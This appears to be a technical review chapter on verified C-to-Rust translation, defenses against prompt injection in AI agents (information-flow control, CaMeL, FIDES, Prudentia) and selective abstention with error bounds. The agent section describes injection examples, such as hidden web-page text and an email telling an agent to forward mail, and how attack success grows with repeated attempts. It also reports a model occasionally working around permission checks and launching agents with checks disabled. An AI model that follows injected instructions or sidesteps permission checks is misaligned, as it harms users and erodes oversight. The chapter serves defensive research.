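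MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluates the TRACTOR teams. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of test programs and three larger projects, released by September 2026. The evaluators run the C and Rust versions on the same inputs and compare their output, return codes and changes to files. They keep some programs hidden until the evaluation, whereas CRUST-Bench shows the tests to the model. ORBIT succeeded on nine of the 13 hardest programs in one TRACTOR set, which is within the range of the six official teams' results.

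A translation's safety is harder to score than its output. Lincoln Laboratory counts only the operations that need unsafe mode, but a library that has to replace a C library directly cannot avoid some of them. One team produced a safe function with an unsafe wrapper around it, as is usual for such libraries, but the wrapper duplicated all of the function's logic and never called the safe version.

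### A model proposes and a checker decides

Tests, compilers and proof checkers can all act as filters on a model's output. Let a be the share of the model's translations that are correct, b the share of correct ones that the check accepts, and e the share of wrong ones that it accepts. Then

coverage = a·b + (1 − a)·e,

selective accuracy = a·b / (a·b + (1 − a)·e).

If a model is right 90% of the time and the tests accept every correct translation and 20% of the wrong ones, coverage is 92% and selective accuracy is about 98%. If a proof checker that accepts no wrong translations replaces the tests, and the model proves 80% of its correct translations, coverage falls to 72% and selective accuracy rises to 100%, relative to the specification. The model's mistakes and failed proofs then reduce coverage but do not add errors.

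The difference grows when the model can keep trying. If it translates a difficult program correctly only 5% of the time and makes independent attempts until one passes the tests, the accepted translation will be wrong about 79% of the time. With the proof checker, extra attempts only take more time and money. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses of language models because the checker rejects any invalid proof, however convincing it looks.

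Writing proofs by hand took too much work for most software. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) notes that the proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler, are eight times as long as the compiler. Kim and colleagues built R2C2, a tool in which AI agents write the proofs. It checks each translation separately instead of verifying a translator once.

R2C2 first compiles the C and Rust programs into LLVM IR, an intermediate language that compilers for both languages share. It needs this step because no formal definition describes the behavior of C and Rust in the same terms. One agent then matches the inputs of the two programs, and another writes a proof in Rocq, a system for machine-checked mathematics. Rocq checks every step, and R2C2 confirms that the agent has not added assumptions of its own. If the agent concludes that the programs differ, it must supply an input that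 shows the difference, and R2C2 runs both programs on that input.

The proof concerns *traces*, which record a program's exchanges with the outside world and its final result. Let Beh(P) be the set of all traces that program P can produce. The translation is correct if

Beh(Rust program) ⊆ Beh(C program),

so the Rust program can do nothing that the C program could not. The condition has the same form as soundness in a static analyzer.

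One example function looks for duplicates in a list by sorting a copy and comparing neighboring entries. The C and Rust versions store the list differently, but both contain a loop. The agent proves that if the two loops are at the same position in the same sorted list, after one more step they either both stop with the same answer or both move on to the next position. The proof covers lists of any length, whereas VERT, an earlier tool, checks loops only up to 14 repetitions.

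Kim and colleagues had a 2026 OpenAI model translate 519 small C programs, averaging 13 lines, into Rust, then ran R2C2 and two earlier tools on the results.

| Tool | Accepted | Reported a difference | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2C2 | 486 | 26 | 7 |
| VERT | 158 | 132 | 229 |
| RustAssure | 147 | 74 | 298 |

R2C2 proved 94% of the translations correct. Only three of the 26 differences it reported were real errors. In one of those three, the C program stores the length of a text in a 32-bit number, which is too small for texts of more than about two billion characters. Given a text of 2³² + 3 characters, the C program reads the first three and continues, while the Rust program stops with an error. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include a text that long.

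The other 23 reports were false alarms, caused by comparing the compiled programs instead of the source code. In 20 of them, a calculation in the C program overflows. The C standard places no requirements on what happens then, so any Rust behavior would have been acceptable, but the compiler had already chosen one result.

VERT wrongly rejected 120 translations that R2C2 proved correct. In 65 of these cases, it gave the function impossible inputs, such as an array with the wrong length. A developer relying on VERT would have needlessly discarded or reworked those translations.

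R2C2 took an average of 23 minutes and cost an average of $2.91 per program, but larger programs take much longer. Its proofs for two functions of a 312-line image-compression library took 12.6 and 7 hours. On 21 of the small programs, including seven of the hardest, three of four models proved every translation, and the fourth proved all but one within the six-hour limit.

Mathematicians accept some AI-written proofs in the same way, after the proof assistant Lean checks them. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* mentions AI-assisted solutions to several problems posed by Paul Erdős.

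### Writing new programs with proofs

A model can also write a program from scratch and prove that it meets a formal specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tests this in three languages that support machine-checked proofs: Dafny, Lean and Verus (an extension of Rust). On a set of about 157 tasks, the best model solved 76% in Dafny but only 31% in Verus. On 4,006 tasks in Lean, the best model solved 38%.

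Models did better when the program already existed and they only had to add the hints that its proof needed. The best model completed 89% of 782 such tasks in Dafny, and 97% were completed by at least one model. A user can reach 97% by running several models and keeping the answers that the verifier accepts.

These scores date from September 2025, and the models that R2C2 uses are more than a year newer. Benchmarks have meanwhile moved toward real projects. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), for example, uses Dalek Bench, where a model has to complete or repair Lean proofs within an existing code base.

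### What the specification leaves out

In a translation, the old program is the specification, but people disagree about which of its behavior to keep. Writing past the end of an array is *undefined behavior* in C, which means the language standard allows anything to happen. R2C2 treats a C program that does this as able to produce any trace, so a translation that rejects an overlong password could pass. Okhravi and colleagues instead take the compiled C program as the reference, even where its output results from undefined behavior. Read literally, their criterion would require the Rust version to greet an attacker who types a password long enough to overflow the array.

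The evaluators currently leave tests with known undefined behavior out of the automatic score and assess them separately. Okhravi and colleagues are unsure how best to handle such cases, but they consider silently changing what a function does the worst option.

A specification can also be too strict. Two of the three errors that R2C2 found occur when the computer runs out of memory. The C function returns a special value, while the Rust function stops the program. Kim and colleagues note that some developers would accept this, because the Rust version reserves memory in the normal way and such failures are rare. If R2C2 assumed that reserving memory always succeeds, it would no longer count the two translations as wrong.

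R2C2's proofs, like Philipp's, do not cover leaks through timing, because traces do not record how long a program takes. Kim and colleagues also chose by hand which inputs each proof covers, for example only lists with at least one entry, so the proof does not apply if an attacker can send an empty list. R2C2 also relies on handwritten descriptions of 25 C and 49 Rust library functions, and a mistake in any description could invalidate a proof.

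Memory safety is also a narrow specification. Wallach notes that a program in a safe language can still misread its input in ways that attackers exploit. In November 2025, a Rust program at the internet company Cloudflare tried to use an absent value and stopped, as Rust requires, which led to an outage.

Many older programs have no specification apart from their code, and often few tests. Wallach questions what "equivalent" means for a translation when the code is the only specification, and thinks evidence of equivalence is harder to produce than the translation. TRACTOR has to produce enough of that evidence to persuade a team to abandon its C code. Developers of a new program have no old version to compare it with, so they have to write down what it should do before a model can prove anything about it.

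## Protecting AI agents from instructions hidden in data

An *AI agent* is a language model connected to *tools*, which are programs the model can call to do things such as search a mailbox or pay a bill. Nobody can write down the right action for every request a user might make, so nobody can prove that an agent always acts correctly. But engineers can write a narrower specification that states which actions an agent must never take because of instructions in a stranger's text.

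Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a bakery's web page. The bakery has added an instruction, in white text on a white background, for AI assistants to finish with a poem about bread, and the agent's summary ends with one. This is *prompt injection*, in which an agent follows instructions in text it should treat as data. The poem is harmless, but an agent that can send email or transfer money might also follow a hidden instruction to do so.

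Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, attributes prompt injection to models receiving the user's request and the text of emails or web pages in a single stream. He named the attack after SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command. Programmers prevent SQL injection by fixing the structure of the command before they insert the user's text. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, explain that this method does not work inside a language model because natural language, unlike SQL, has no grammar that separates commands from data, and models learn to follow instructions wherever they appear.

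### Attackers who can try again

Developers first responded by training models to ignore injected instructions and training filters to detect them. These defenses are statistical, so developers report how often they work on a sample of attacks. Willison argues that blocking 99% of attacks is not enough, because attackers will look for the 1% that succeed.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

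1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 1%, this is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. An attempt may cost no more than an email.

In coding tasks, attackers succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100, according to figures that Narisetty and colleagues cite. The single-attempt rate therefore greatly understates the risk from an attacker who can keep trying. The attempts were not independent, since independent attempts would have succeeded in 38% of cases with ten and 99% with 100. Repeated attempts probably keep failing in some situations and succeed easily in others.

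Attackers also choose what to send, so the average error rate in the total-error formula does not apply to them. An attacker who finds one text that works can send it to every user of the same model. Attackers who adapted to each defense have bypassed twelve published defenses of this kind, succeeding more than 90% of the time against most of them.

Researchers from the security company Gray Swan, several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes ran a public competition to hijack AI agents without the user noticing. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models, and that no model withstood them all.

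### Labeling data

*Information-flow control* uses ordinary code to check the actions a model requests, without changing the model itself. As with translated programs and proof checkers, a deterministic component decides whether to accept what a learned one proposes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from Google, several universities and other companies, argues for treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing security outside it.

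The checking code can track where the information behind an action came from, but it cannot judge whether the action is sensible. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) attach two labels to every piece of data. An *integrity* label marks data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), depending on whether an attacker could have written it. A *confidentiality* label lists who may read the data.

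When a program derives new data from old, it combines the labels, an operation written ⊔. For integrity,

T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U, U ⊔ U = U,

so one untrusted ingredient makes the result untrusted. For confidentiality, the new data may go only to people who were allowed to read all of the old data. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

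Nobody can reliably tell which words in a language model's input influenced its output, so the code gives the output the combined label of everything the model has read. Like the ranges that Astrée computes, this label is conservative. It can mark harmless output as untrusted, but it does not mark output as trusted if the model has read anything untrusted.

Before a tool runs, the code compares the labels with a policy. Costa and colleagues use two basic policies. Under one, a tool with real consequences, such as a bank transfer, runs only if

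ℓ(call) ⊔ ℓ(a₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(aₙ) = T,

where ℓ(call) is the integrity label of the decision to use the tool and ℓ(a₁) to ℓ(aₙ) are the labels of the values passed to it. Under the other, a tool that sends data out runs only if every recipient may read that data. Policies can also be more specific. A policy for sending messages might require a trusted decision and a trusted recipient but accept untrusted text in the message.

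Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One email contains an instruction to forward the user's mail to a stranger. Once the agent has read that email, everything it proposes carries the label U. The first policy therefore blocks the forwarding even if the model tries to follow the instruction, but it also blocks sending the summary to the manager.

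### Separating planning from reading

The agent can keep its trusted label if the model that plans never sees the emails. In a design Willison proposed in 2023, a *planning model* takes the user's request and chooses the tools, while a *quarantined model* reads untrusted text and has no tools.

To forward three emails to a colleague, the planning model first requests the emails. The software stores them in a variable and returns only the variable's name. The planning model then requests a message to the colleague, using the variable's name in place of the emails' text, and the software fills in the text. If the user wants a summary, the planning model has the quarantined model write one into a second variable. A malicious email could still make the summary misleading, but it could not change who receives the summary or cause another tool to run.

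For some tasks, the planner has to learn something about the data before it can choose its next step. If the user says, "Check whether anyone wants to meet, and if so, add it to my calendar," the planner needs to know whether any email proposes a meeting. It can ask the quarantined model for an answer limited to yes or no. An attacker who controls an email can influence that answer but can't fit an instruction into one bit. The designers can include this limit in the answer's label, so that a policy accepts an untrusted yes or no but rejects untrusted text of unrestricted length.

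### CaMeL and FIDES

Keeping the planner away from untrusted text does not protect the values that its plan uses. Willison describes a request to send Bob a document, where Bob's address is in a file of meeting notes. The planner's steps are correct: look up the address, then send the document. But if someone has tampered with the notes, the quarantined model may return the wrong address.

CaMeL, published in March 2025 by researchers including a team at Google DeepMind, closes this gap by tracking the origin of every value. Its planning model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and records which values derive from which others. It labels an address taken from the notes as coming from them, so it can check the address against the user's known contacts or ask the user before sending anything.

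FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, plans one step at a time. It hides a tool's result in a variable only if showing it would make the planner's context untrusted. The planner may also open a variable and read it in full, but the context then loses its trusted label. In CaMeL, the plan cannot depend on what the tools return.

Both teams tested their systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts, with injections planted in the data. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with no successful injection of the kind it guards against, while an undefended agent completed 84%. CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens, the units of text that language model users pay for, as the undefended agent.

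With the policy checks off, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, Costa and colleagues counted no successful injections, after inspecting and excluding three that AgentDojo's scoring had listed as successes. Some of the cases they excluded this way changed only the text of an answer or sent a message that the policy allowed.

The checks also stopped legitimate work. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o and with no attack under way, the agents completed the following shares of tasks:

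| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Basic, with checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

Averaged over the four settings, FIDES completed 50% of tasks, while the basic agent completed 42% with checks and 84% without them. This is not evidence that CaMeL is the better system, because the two teams used different models and policies. FIDES failed many banking tasks because they required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. It failed others because GPT-4o mixed up variable names or opened variables it did not need. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's completion rate on the travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%.

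An action can satisfy the policy and still be unwise. In one AgentDojo task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transactions' descriptions, so the model received only trusted data such as amounts and dates. It classified a large payment as suspicious and changed the password without reading what the payment was for. AgentDojo counted the task as completed.

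### What the guarantees assume

The guarantees hold for any text an attacker might write, as long as the user, the planning model and the tools' own code are trustworthy. The policies must also forbid what the organization wants to prevent, and every label must be correct when data enters the system. If a user pastes a stranger's text into a request, for example, that text gets a trusted label. Narisetty and colleagues add that the deployed version of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it.

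FIDES also tracks only direct flows of information, so someone who can watch which tools an agent uses may infer a little about the private data that led to each choice. The formal model leaves out timing, as Philipp's proofs did. Costa and colleagues could have required a stronger property that rules out indirect flows, but it would forbid nearly every publicly visible action after an agent has read something private. CaMeL's developers demonstrated leaks through indirect flows in their own system.

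Labels cannot prevent harm that results from permitted actions. For example, a poisoned document can cause an agent to write a false summary that a person then acts on. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) notes that agents may also combine individually harmless operations into an unsafe sequence.

Agents that remember earlier requests need labels that last as long as their memory. Otherwise, an agent could save untrusted text and later mistake it for its own trusted notes. *SPA* (2026) presents a design that keeps the labels on stored results and fixes the complete plan for each request before any tool runs. In its tests on a version of AgentDojo with linked requests, stronger enforcement again reduced the number of tasks the agent could complete.

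### Counting approvals

Agents with these defenses complete fewer tasks, but *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing agents by completed tasks alone is unfair because it ignores how much human help each agent needs. Agents in real use rarely act without supervision. For example, GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, uses read-only tools by itself but asks the user to approve other tool calls. An undefended agent that completes 84% of its tasks in a benchmark would, in practice, interrupt its user repeatedly.

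Kolluri and colleagues therefore count interruptions. "HITL" stands for "human in the loop". Let τᵢ be the sequence of tool calls that an agent makes on task i, and v(τᵢ) the number of those calls that do not satisfy the policy and so need a person's approval. For a set of n tasks,

HITL load = Σ v(τᵢ), summed over the tasks the agent completes,

TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with v(τᵢ) ≤ k) / n.

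TCR is the task completion rate. If an agent attempts four tasks, fails one and completes the others with zero, one and three approvals, its HITL load is 4. Its TCR@0 is 25%, TCR@1 is 50%, and TCR@3 is 75%. TCR@0 measures what the agent can do alone, so it corresponds to coverage. TCR@∞ measures what it can do if someone approves every legitimate request.

Earlier studies had reported TCR@0 for the defended agents and compared it with TCR@∞ for the undefended ones. The difference between those two numbers mixes the cost of the defense with the benefit of unlimited approvals. With OpenAI's GPT-5 on AgentDojo, the results were:

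| Agent | TCR@0 | TCR@∞ | HITL load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, asks before every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic with labels | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

On equal terms, FIDES is ahead of the basic agent by 22 percentage points with no approvals and by about 7 with unlimited approvals. The older method would compare FIDES's 57.1% with the basic agent's 72.3%, which makes security appear to lower the score by 15 points.

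A stricter check can reduce interruptions because it supplies information that the basic agent lacks. Without labels, the software cannot distinguish a payment the user requested from one prompted by text on a web page, so the user has to approve both. With labels, it can establish that no untrusted text influenced the first payment and let it through. The second row of the table isolates this effect because the agent behaves exactly as in the first row and only the rule for requesting approval changes. With the smaller model o3-mini, the same change reduced the load from 48.2 to 32.4, so about a third of the approvals had been unnecessary for security.

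These approvals may have been useful for reasons other than security. A person reviewing a payment can notice that the model misread the amount, which no label shows. Kolluri and colleagues therefore claim only that information-flow control can replace approvals whose purpose is security. They also point out that people who see many requests start to approve them without reading, so they may review a shorter list more carefully. Their experiments could not test this because no people took part. The researchers counted the requests and assumed that a person would approve legitimate actions and stop malicious ones.

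### Prudentia and the ten-item list

FIDES's planner is not given the policies, so it sometimes opens a variable unnecessarily and then needs approval for everything that follows. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia on top of FIDES and gave the planner the labels and policies. Before it opens a variable, Prudentia must state why this is necessary and which tools it plans to use afterward. In one test, it had to summarize three appointments and find a password-reset link in an email. Neither task involved a consequential action, so it read the untrusted text and finished without requesting approval.

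Prudentia can also ask the user to *endorse* a piece of data, which changes its label to trusted. Suppose an email contains a to-do list of ten items, each requiring a consequential action. If the agent reads the email without endorsement, its context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve all ten actions separately. If the user endorses the email first, one approval is enough. That approval matters more, though, because the user has to notice any item that does not belong on the list before the agent carries out all ten.

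Prudentia with GPT-5 completed slightly more tasks on its own (72.7%) than the basic agent did with unlimited approvals (72.3%). It needed about one approval for every eleven tasks it completed, while the basic agent needed about three for every four. This result depends on a capable planner. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed fewer tasks alone than FIDES did (42.5% compared with 50.3%) and had three times the HITL load. The load can mislead by itself because it leaves out failed tasks. FIDES's load with GPT-4o was low partly because it completed only 56% of the tasks even with help. Prudentia also takes more computing. With GPT-4o, it cost between 4 and 6 cents per task, compared with about 1 cent or less for the basic agent with labels.

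WASP, a second benchmark, tests web-browsing agents on copies of GitLab and Reddit. The agent tries to comment on a post or vote for it, while attackers plant instructions in posts. Across four models, attackers diverted the basic agent in 15% to 29% of cases on GitLab and 36% to 61% on Reddit. They never diverted Prudentia, which required no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent with every model. With o4-mini, Prudentia completed 64% of the Reddit tasks, while the basic agent completed 36% because the planted instructions often confused it.

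The perfect score is partly due to the choice of tasks. An agent can vote for a post without reading it, so Prudentia never had to open a variable. In AgentDojo, by contrast, more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks require the agent to look at data before deciding what to do.

### The case for trained defenses

Many people want an agent so that it can read something and act on it, and Narisetty and colleagues consider these tasks the deepest open problem for deterministic defenses. A model trained to recognize injections can attempt all such tasks. It may also resist a planted instruction to write a false summary, which no policy on tools would catch, and nobody has to write policies for it. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking through such policies.

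Trained defenses have also improved quickly. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark with 19 scenarios. A single attempt succeeded about 18% of the time against the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.1% of the time against Mythos Preview. After 100 attempts, the rate for Mythos Preview was still close to zero, though it would have reached about 10% if the attempts had been independent. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, had the lowest score yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, calls it the company's most robust model so far on an external test of indirect prompt injection.

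An attack success rate near zero describes only the attacks that testers tried in those scenarios, and it gives no bound for others. OpenAI has said that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. A user facing ordinary attackers might still reasonably prefer a model with a rate near zero to an agent that fails a quarter of its tasks. But buyers have trouble comparing models, because developers publish different measurements. VentureBeat compared disclosures from three developers and found that only one showed how the success rate rises with repeated attempts.

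### How well tested are the deterministic defenses?

Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that builds deterministic defenses, warned in June 2026 that these defenses have mostly been tested on fixed sets of attacks written before the defenses existed. The trained defenses that later failed had done well on the same kind of test. There is not yet a standard, independent evaluation in which attackers can study a deterministic defense and adapt to it.

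The warning applies less to the rule than to its assumptions. If the labels, policies and code are correct, no choice of words will get an untrusted decision past the check, and a benchmark adds little to that argument. A benchmark could reveal wrong labels, but AgentDojo is poorly suited to this because Costa and colleagues labeled a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. They therefore knew in advance where the attacks would come from, while a company installing such a system has to work this out.

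Narisetty and colleagues began the missing evaluation by testing Progent, a defense that checks each tool call against rules written by a language model. On a small open model, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed with Progent in mind succeeded 2.6% of the time. Task completion under attack fell from 45% to 27%. They tried one style of attack on a weak model and acknowledge that the 2.6% may reflect a weak attack.

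Products already combine trained models with checks outside the model. Kolluri and colleagues list OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's computer-use agent and GitHub Copilot, all of which prompt a person to confirm consequential actions. None tracks labels as FIDES does, so they sometimes request confirmation unnecessarily and may miss actions that need it.

The model must also be unable to switch off any outside check. Since the 1970s, security engineers have required the same of a *reference monitor*, the part of a system that decides whether each action may proceed. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found that the model rarely worked around broken permission checks and very rarely started other agents with those checks disabled. This behavior occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. No attacker was involved, but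 an agent running without permission checks also loses the protection they provide against injected instructions.

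## Language models that decline to answer when unsure

A crash, a proof checker or a policy on labels can reject a model's output however convincing it looks. Most factual questions, such as when a treaty was signed, have no such check. A system can still estimate how likely each answer is to be correct and withhold the doubtful ones. It then answers fewer questions, but a larger share of its answers should be right.

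### When to withhold an answer

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right one costs nothing and abstaining costs d. Let p be the probability that the model's best answer is right. Answering has an expected cost of 1 − p, so abstaining is cheaper when d < 1 − p, which is the same as

p < 1 − d.

This is *Chow's rule*, after C. K. Chow, who analyzed the trade-off between errors and rejections in a 1970 paper. If a wrong answer costs a company $100 and passing the question to an employee costs $2, d is 0.02 and the model should answer only when it is at least 98% sure. If a wrong answer costs $4, d is 0.5 and the model needs to be only 50% sure.

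The penalty for abstaining, d, also includes the errors of whoever answers instead. If asking a person adds no other penalty and that person answers a share q of these questions wrongly, d equals q. Chow's rule then amounts to giving each question to the model or the person, whichever is more likely to be right.

Developers rarely know p. They have the model's *confidence score*, but answers scored 0.98 may be right only 90% of the time. They can still use the score to rank answers and choose a cut-off from data. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes two ways to choose the cut-off. Developers can set a maximum selective risk and maximize coverage, as they might for a system that reads medical scans, or set a minimum coverage and minimize risk.

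### The risk–coverage curve

To see what every possible threshold would do, developers sort a set of answers from most to least confident. For each coverage c, they compute r(c), the error rate among the most confident fraction c. The plot of r against c is the *risk–coverage curve*. The area under it,

AURC = ∫₀¹ r(c) dc,

is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. With only a few answers, the area is roughly the average of the risks after each one. Here are three systems that each answer five questions and get two wrong:

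| Answers, most confident first | Risk after 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 answers | Average |
|---|---|---|
| right, right, right, wrong, wrong | 0%, 0%, 0%, 25%, 40% | 13% |
| right, right, wrong, right, wrong | 0%, 0%, 33%, 25%, 40% | 20% |
| wrong, wrong, right, right, right | 100%, 100%, 67%, 50%, 40% | 71% |

Abstaining helps only if a model's confidence is higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. If confidence and correctness are unrelated, discarding the least confident answers removes right and wrong ones in equal proportion, and the curve stays flat at the overall error rate. In the last row, the system assigns its highest confidence to wrong answers, so its risk rises as it answers fewer questions.

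A related measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means the scores rank answers perfectly, and 0.5 means they rank them no better than chance.

A fair comparison of two systems' accuracy requires equal coverage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, give the example of one model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The first gives wrong answers to 0.05% of all questions and the second to 8%. But the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident.

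### Asking a model to check its own answer

A language model assigns a probability to each token it could write, so developers can compute a confidence score from the probabilities of the tokens in an answer. Another method, *self-verification*, is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability of "True" as the score.

Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, compared these scores on two sets of multiple-choice questions. ARC-Challenge contains difficult school science questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. Phalod tested five small open models and used two token-based scores, one averaging the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens and the other adding them up. For Qwen-7B, the error rates were:

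| Confidence score | ARC, 80% coverage | ARC, 50% coverage | TruthfulQA, 80% coverage | TruthfulQA, 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over tokens | 36.9% | 36.2% | 44.4% | 39.2% |
| Self-verification | 27.1% | 12.1% | 39.5% | 35.1% |
| Sum over tokens | 23.5% | 14.8% | 37.5% | 25.7% |

With the average, discarding half of Qwen-7B's answers barely reduced its 39.8% error rate on the ARC questions. Self-verification raised AUROC from 0.555 to 0.886. At an error rate of at most 10%, it raised coverage from 0.9% to 46.3%.

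On TruthfulQA, self-verification raised Qwen-7B's AUROC only from 0.593 to 0.667, and almost no answers met the 10% limit. The sum over tokens reached 0.742 without asking the model a second question. Part of the sum's lead may come from better answers, because Phalod also used each token-based score to choose the answers, but applied self-verification to answers chosen with the average over tokens.

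For TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, self-verification on TruthfulQA lowered AUROC from 0.562 to 0.363. Its average risk over the curve was 81%, compared with 73.5% if it had answered every question. Phalod suggests that a model may detect a reasoning error more easily than a falsehood it has learned, but the experiment cannot establish this because the two question sets also differ in other ways. Much larger current models may also behave differently. Developers still have to test self-verification on the task they intend to use it for.

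### A threshold with a guarantee

A low error rate on a sample may be luck. Suppose developers fix a threshold in advance, try the system on questions with known answers and find 5 errors among 1,000 accepted answers. The measured rate is 0.5%. To find the highest rate that this result still supports at 95% confidence, they solve for the p at which

P(at most 5 errors in 1,000 answers) = 5%.

The solution, known as the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, is about 1.05%, twice the measured error rate. If the true error rate were higher, a sample with so few errors would occur less than 5% of the time, so the developers can claim this bound. A simpler bound, Hoeffding's, adds √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) to the measured rate, where n is the number of accepted answers and δ is the permitted chance that the bound is wrong. With the same data, it gives 4.4%.

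Developers usually want to choose the threshold from the data as well. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a procedure that uses a *calibration set*, a collection of questions with known answers that the developers set aside for this purpose:

1. List K candidate thresholds before looking at the results.
2. For each threshold, count the accepted answers and the errors among them.
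3. Compute an upper bound on each error rate at confidence 1 − δ/K.
4. Choose the loosest threshold whose bound is at or below the target. If there is none, report that the target is unattainable.

The division by K corrects for having tried several thresholds. Each bound has a small chance of being too low, and developers who pick the loosest threshold that passes are more likely to pick one whose bound is too low. If each bound fails with probability at most δ/K, the chance that any of the K bounds fails is at most δ, so the guarantee holds whichever threshold the developers choose. With 20 candidate thresholds, the correction raises the bound for 5 errors in 1,000 to about 1.5%.

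Suppose the target is 2%, δ is 5%, and developers try three thresholds on 2,500 questions:

| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Measured rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Medium | 1,500 | 15 | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| Loose | 2,000 | 40 | 2.0% | 2.8% |

They have to choose the medium threshold. The loose one met the target on the sample, but the data do not show that it will do so in general. The guarantee lowers coverage by 20 percentage points here. The decision model Jev lost even more coverage when Rafe and Das required a guarantee.

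This approach goes back to Geifman and El-Yaniv's *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). Their algorithm, Selection with Guaranteed Risk, starts with a trained network. The developer sets a tolerable risk and δ, the allowed probability of exceeding that risk, and the algorithm looks for the selection rule with the most coverage that meets both requirements. El-Yaniv's earlier work with Wiener had instead sought error-free learning. *Trading via Selective Classification* (2021) applies the 2017 algorithm to financial trading.

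*Conformal risk control* provides a different guarantee. As Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, explain, it keeps the expected value of a loss at or below a target α, provided that the loss is bounded and moves in only one direction as the threshold changes. The error rate among accepted answers does not qualify, because a stricter threshold may discard a right answer and raise the rate. Developers can instead count a loss of 1 when the system answers wrongly and 0 when it answers correctly or abstains. If k of n calibration questions receive wrong answers, a threshold is acceptable when

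(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 1,000 questions and a target of 5%, the system may give up to 49 wrong answers. If it answered only 100, it could meet the target with almost half its answers wrong. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too loose. Developers who want to limit selective risk with a stated confidence need the upper bound.

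### How much coverage is left

Dong and Shinnou tested their procedure on seven open models, using *semantic entropy* as the main score. This measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it answers the same question ten times. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Llama-3.1-8B got 11.5% wrong when it answered everything. With a target error rate of 5%, it answered 72% of the questions and got 4.2% of those wrong. Qwen2.5-3B got 16.3% wrong when it answered everything. The procedure found no acceptable threshold for this model in 34 of 100 random divisions of the data, and in the others the model answered 24% of questions on average. For Vicuna-7B, the procedure failed in 99 of the 100 divisions.

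For Llama, with the same questions and confidence scores, the procedure failed in 52 of the 100 divisions when it used Hoeffding's bound and in none when it used the Clopper–Pearson bound.

These experiments did not follow the proven procedure exactly. Dong and Shinnou used δ instead of δ/K, arguing that they could test the thresholds in sequence because risk changes almost steadily with the threshold. Sequential testing normally has to stop at the first failure, but their algorithm continues and keeps the last threshold that passes. The measured error rates were mostly below the targets, but this does not follow from the proof.

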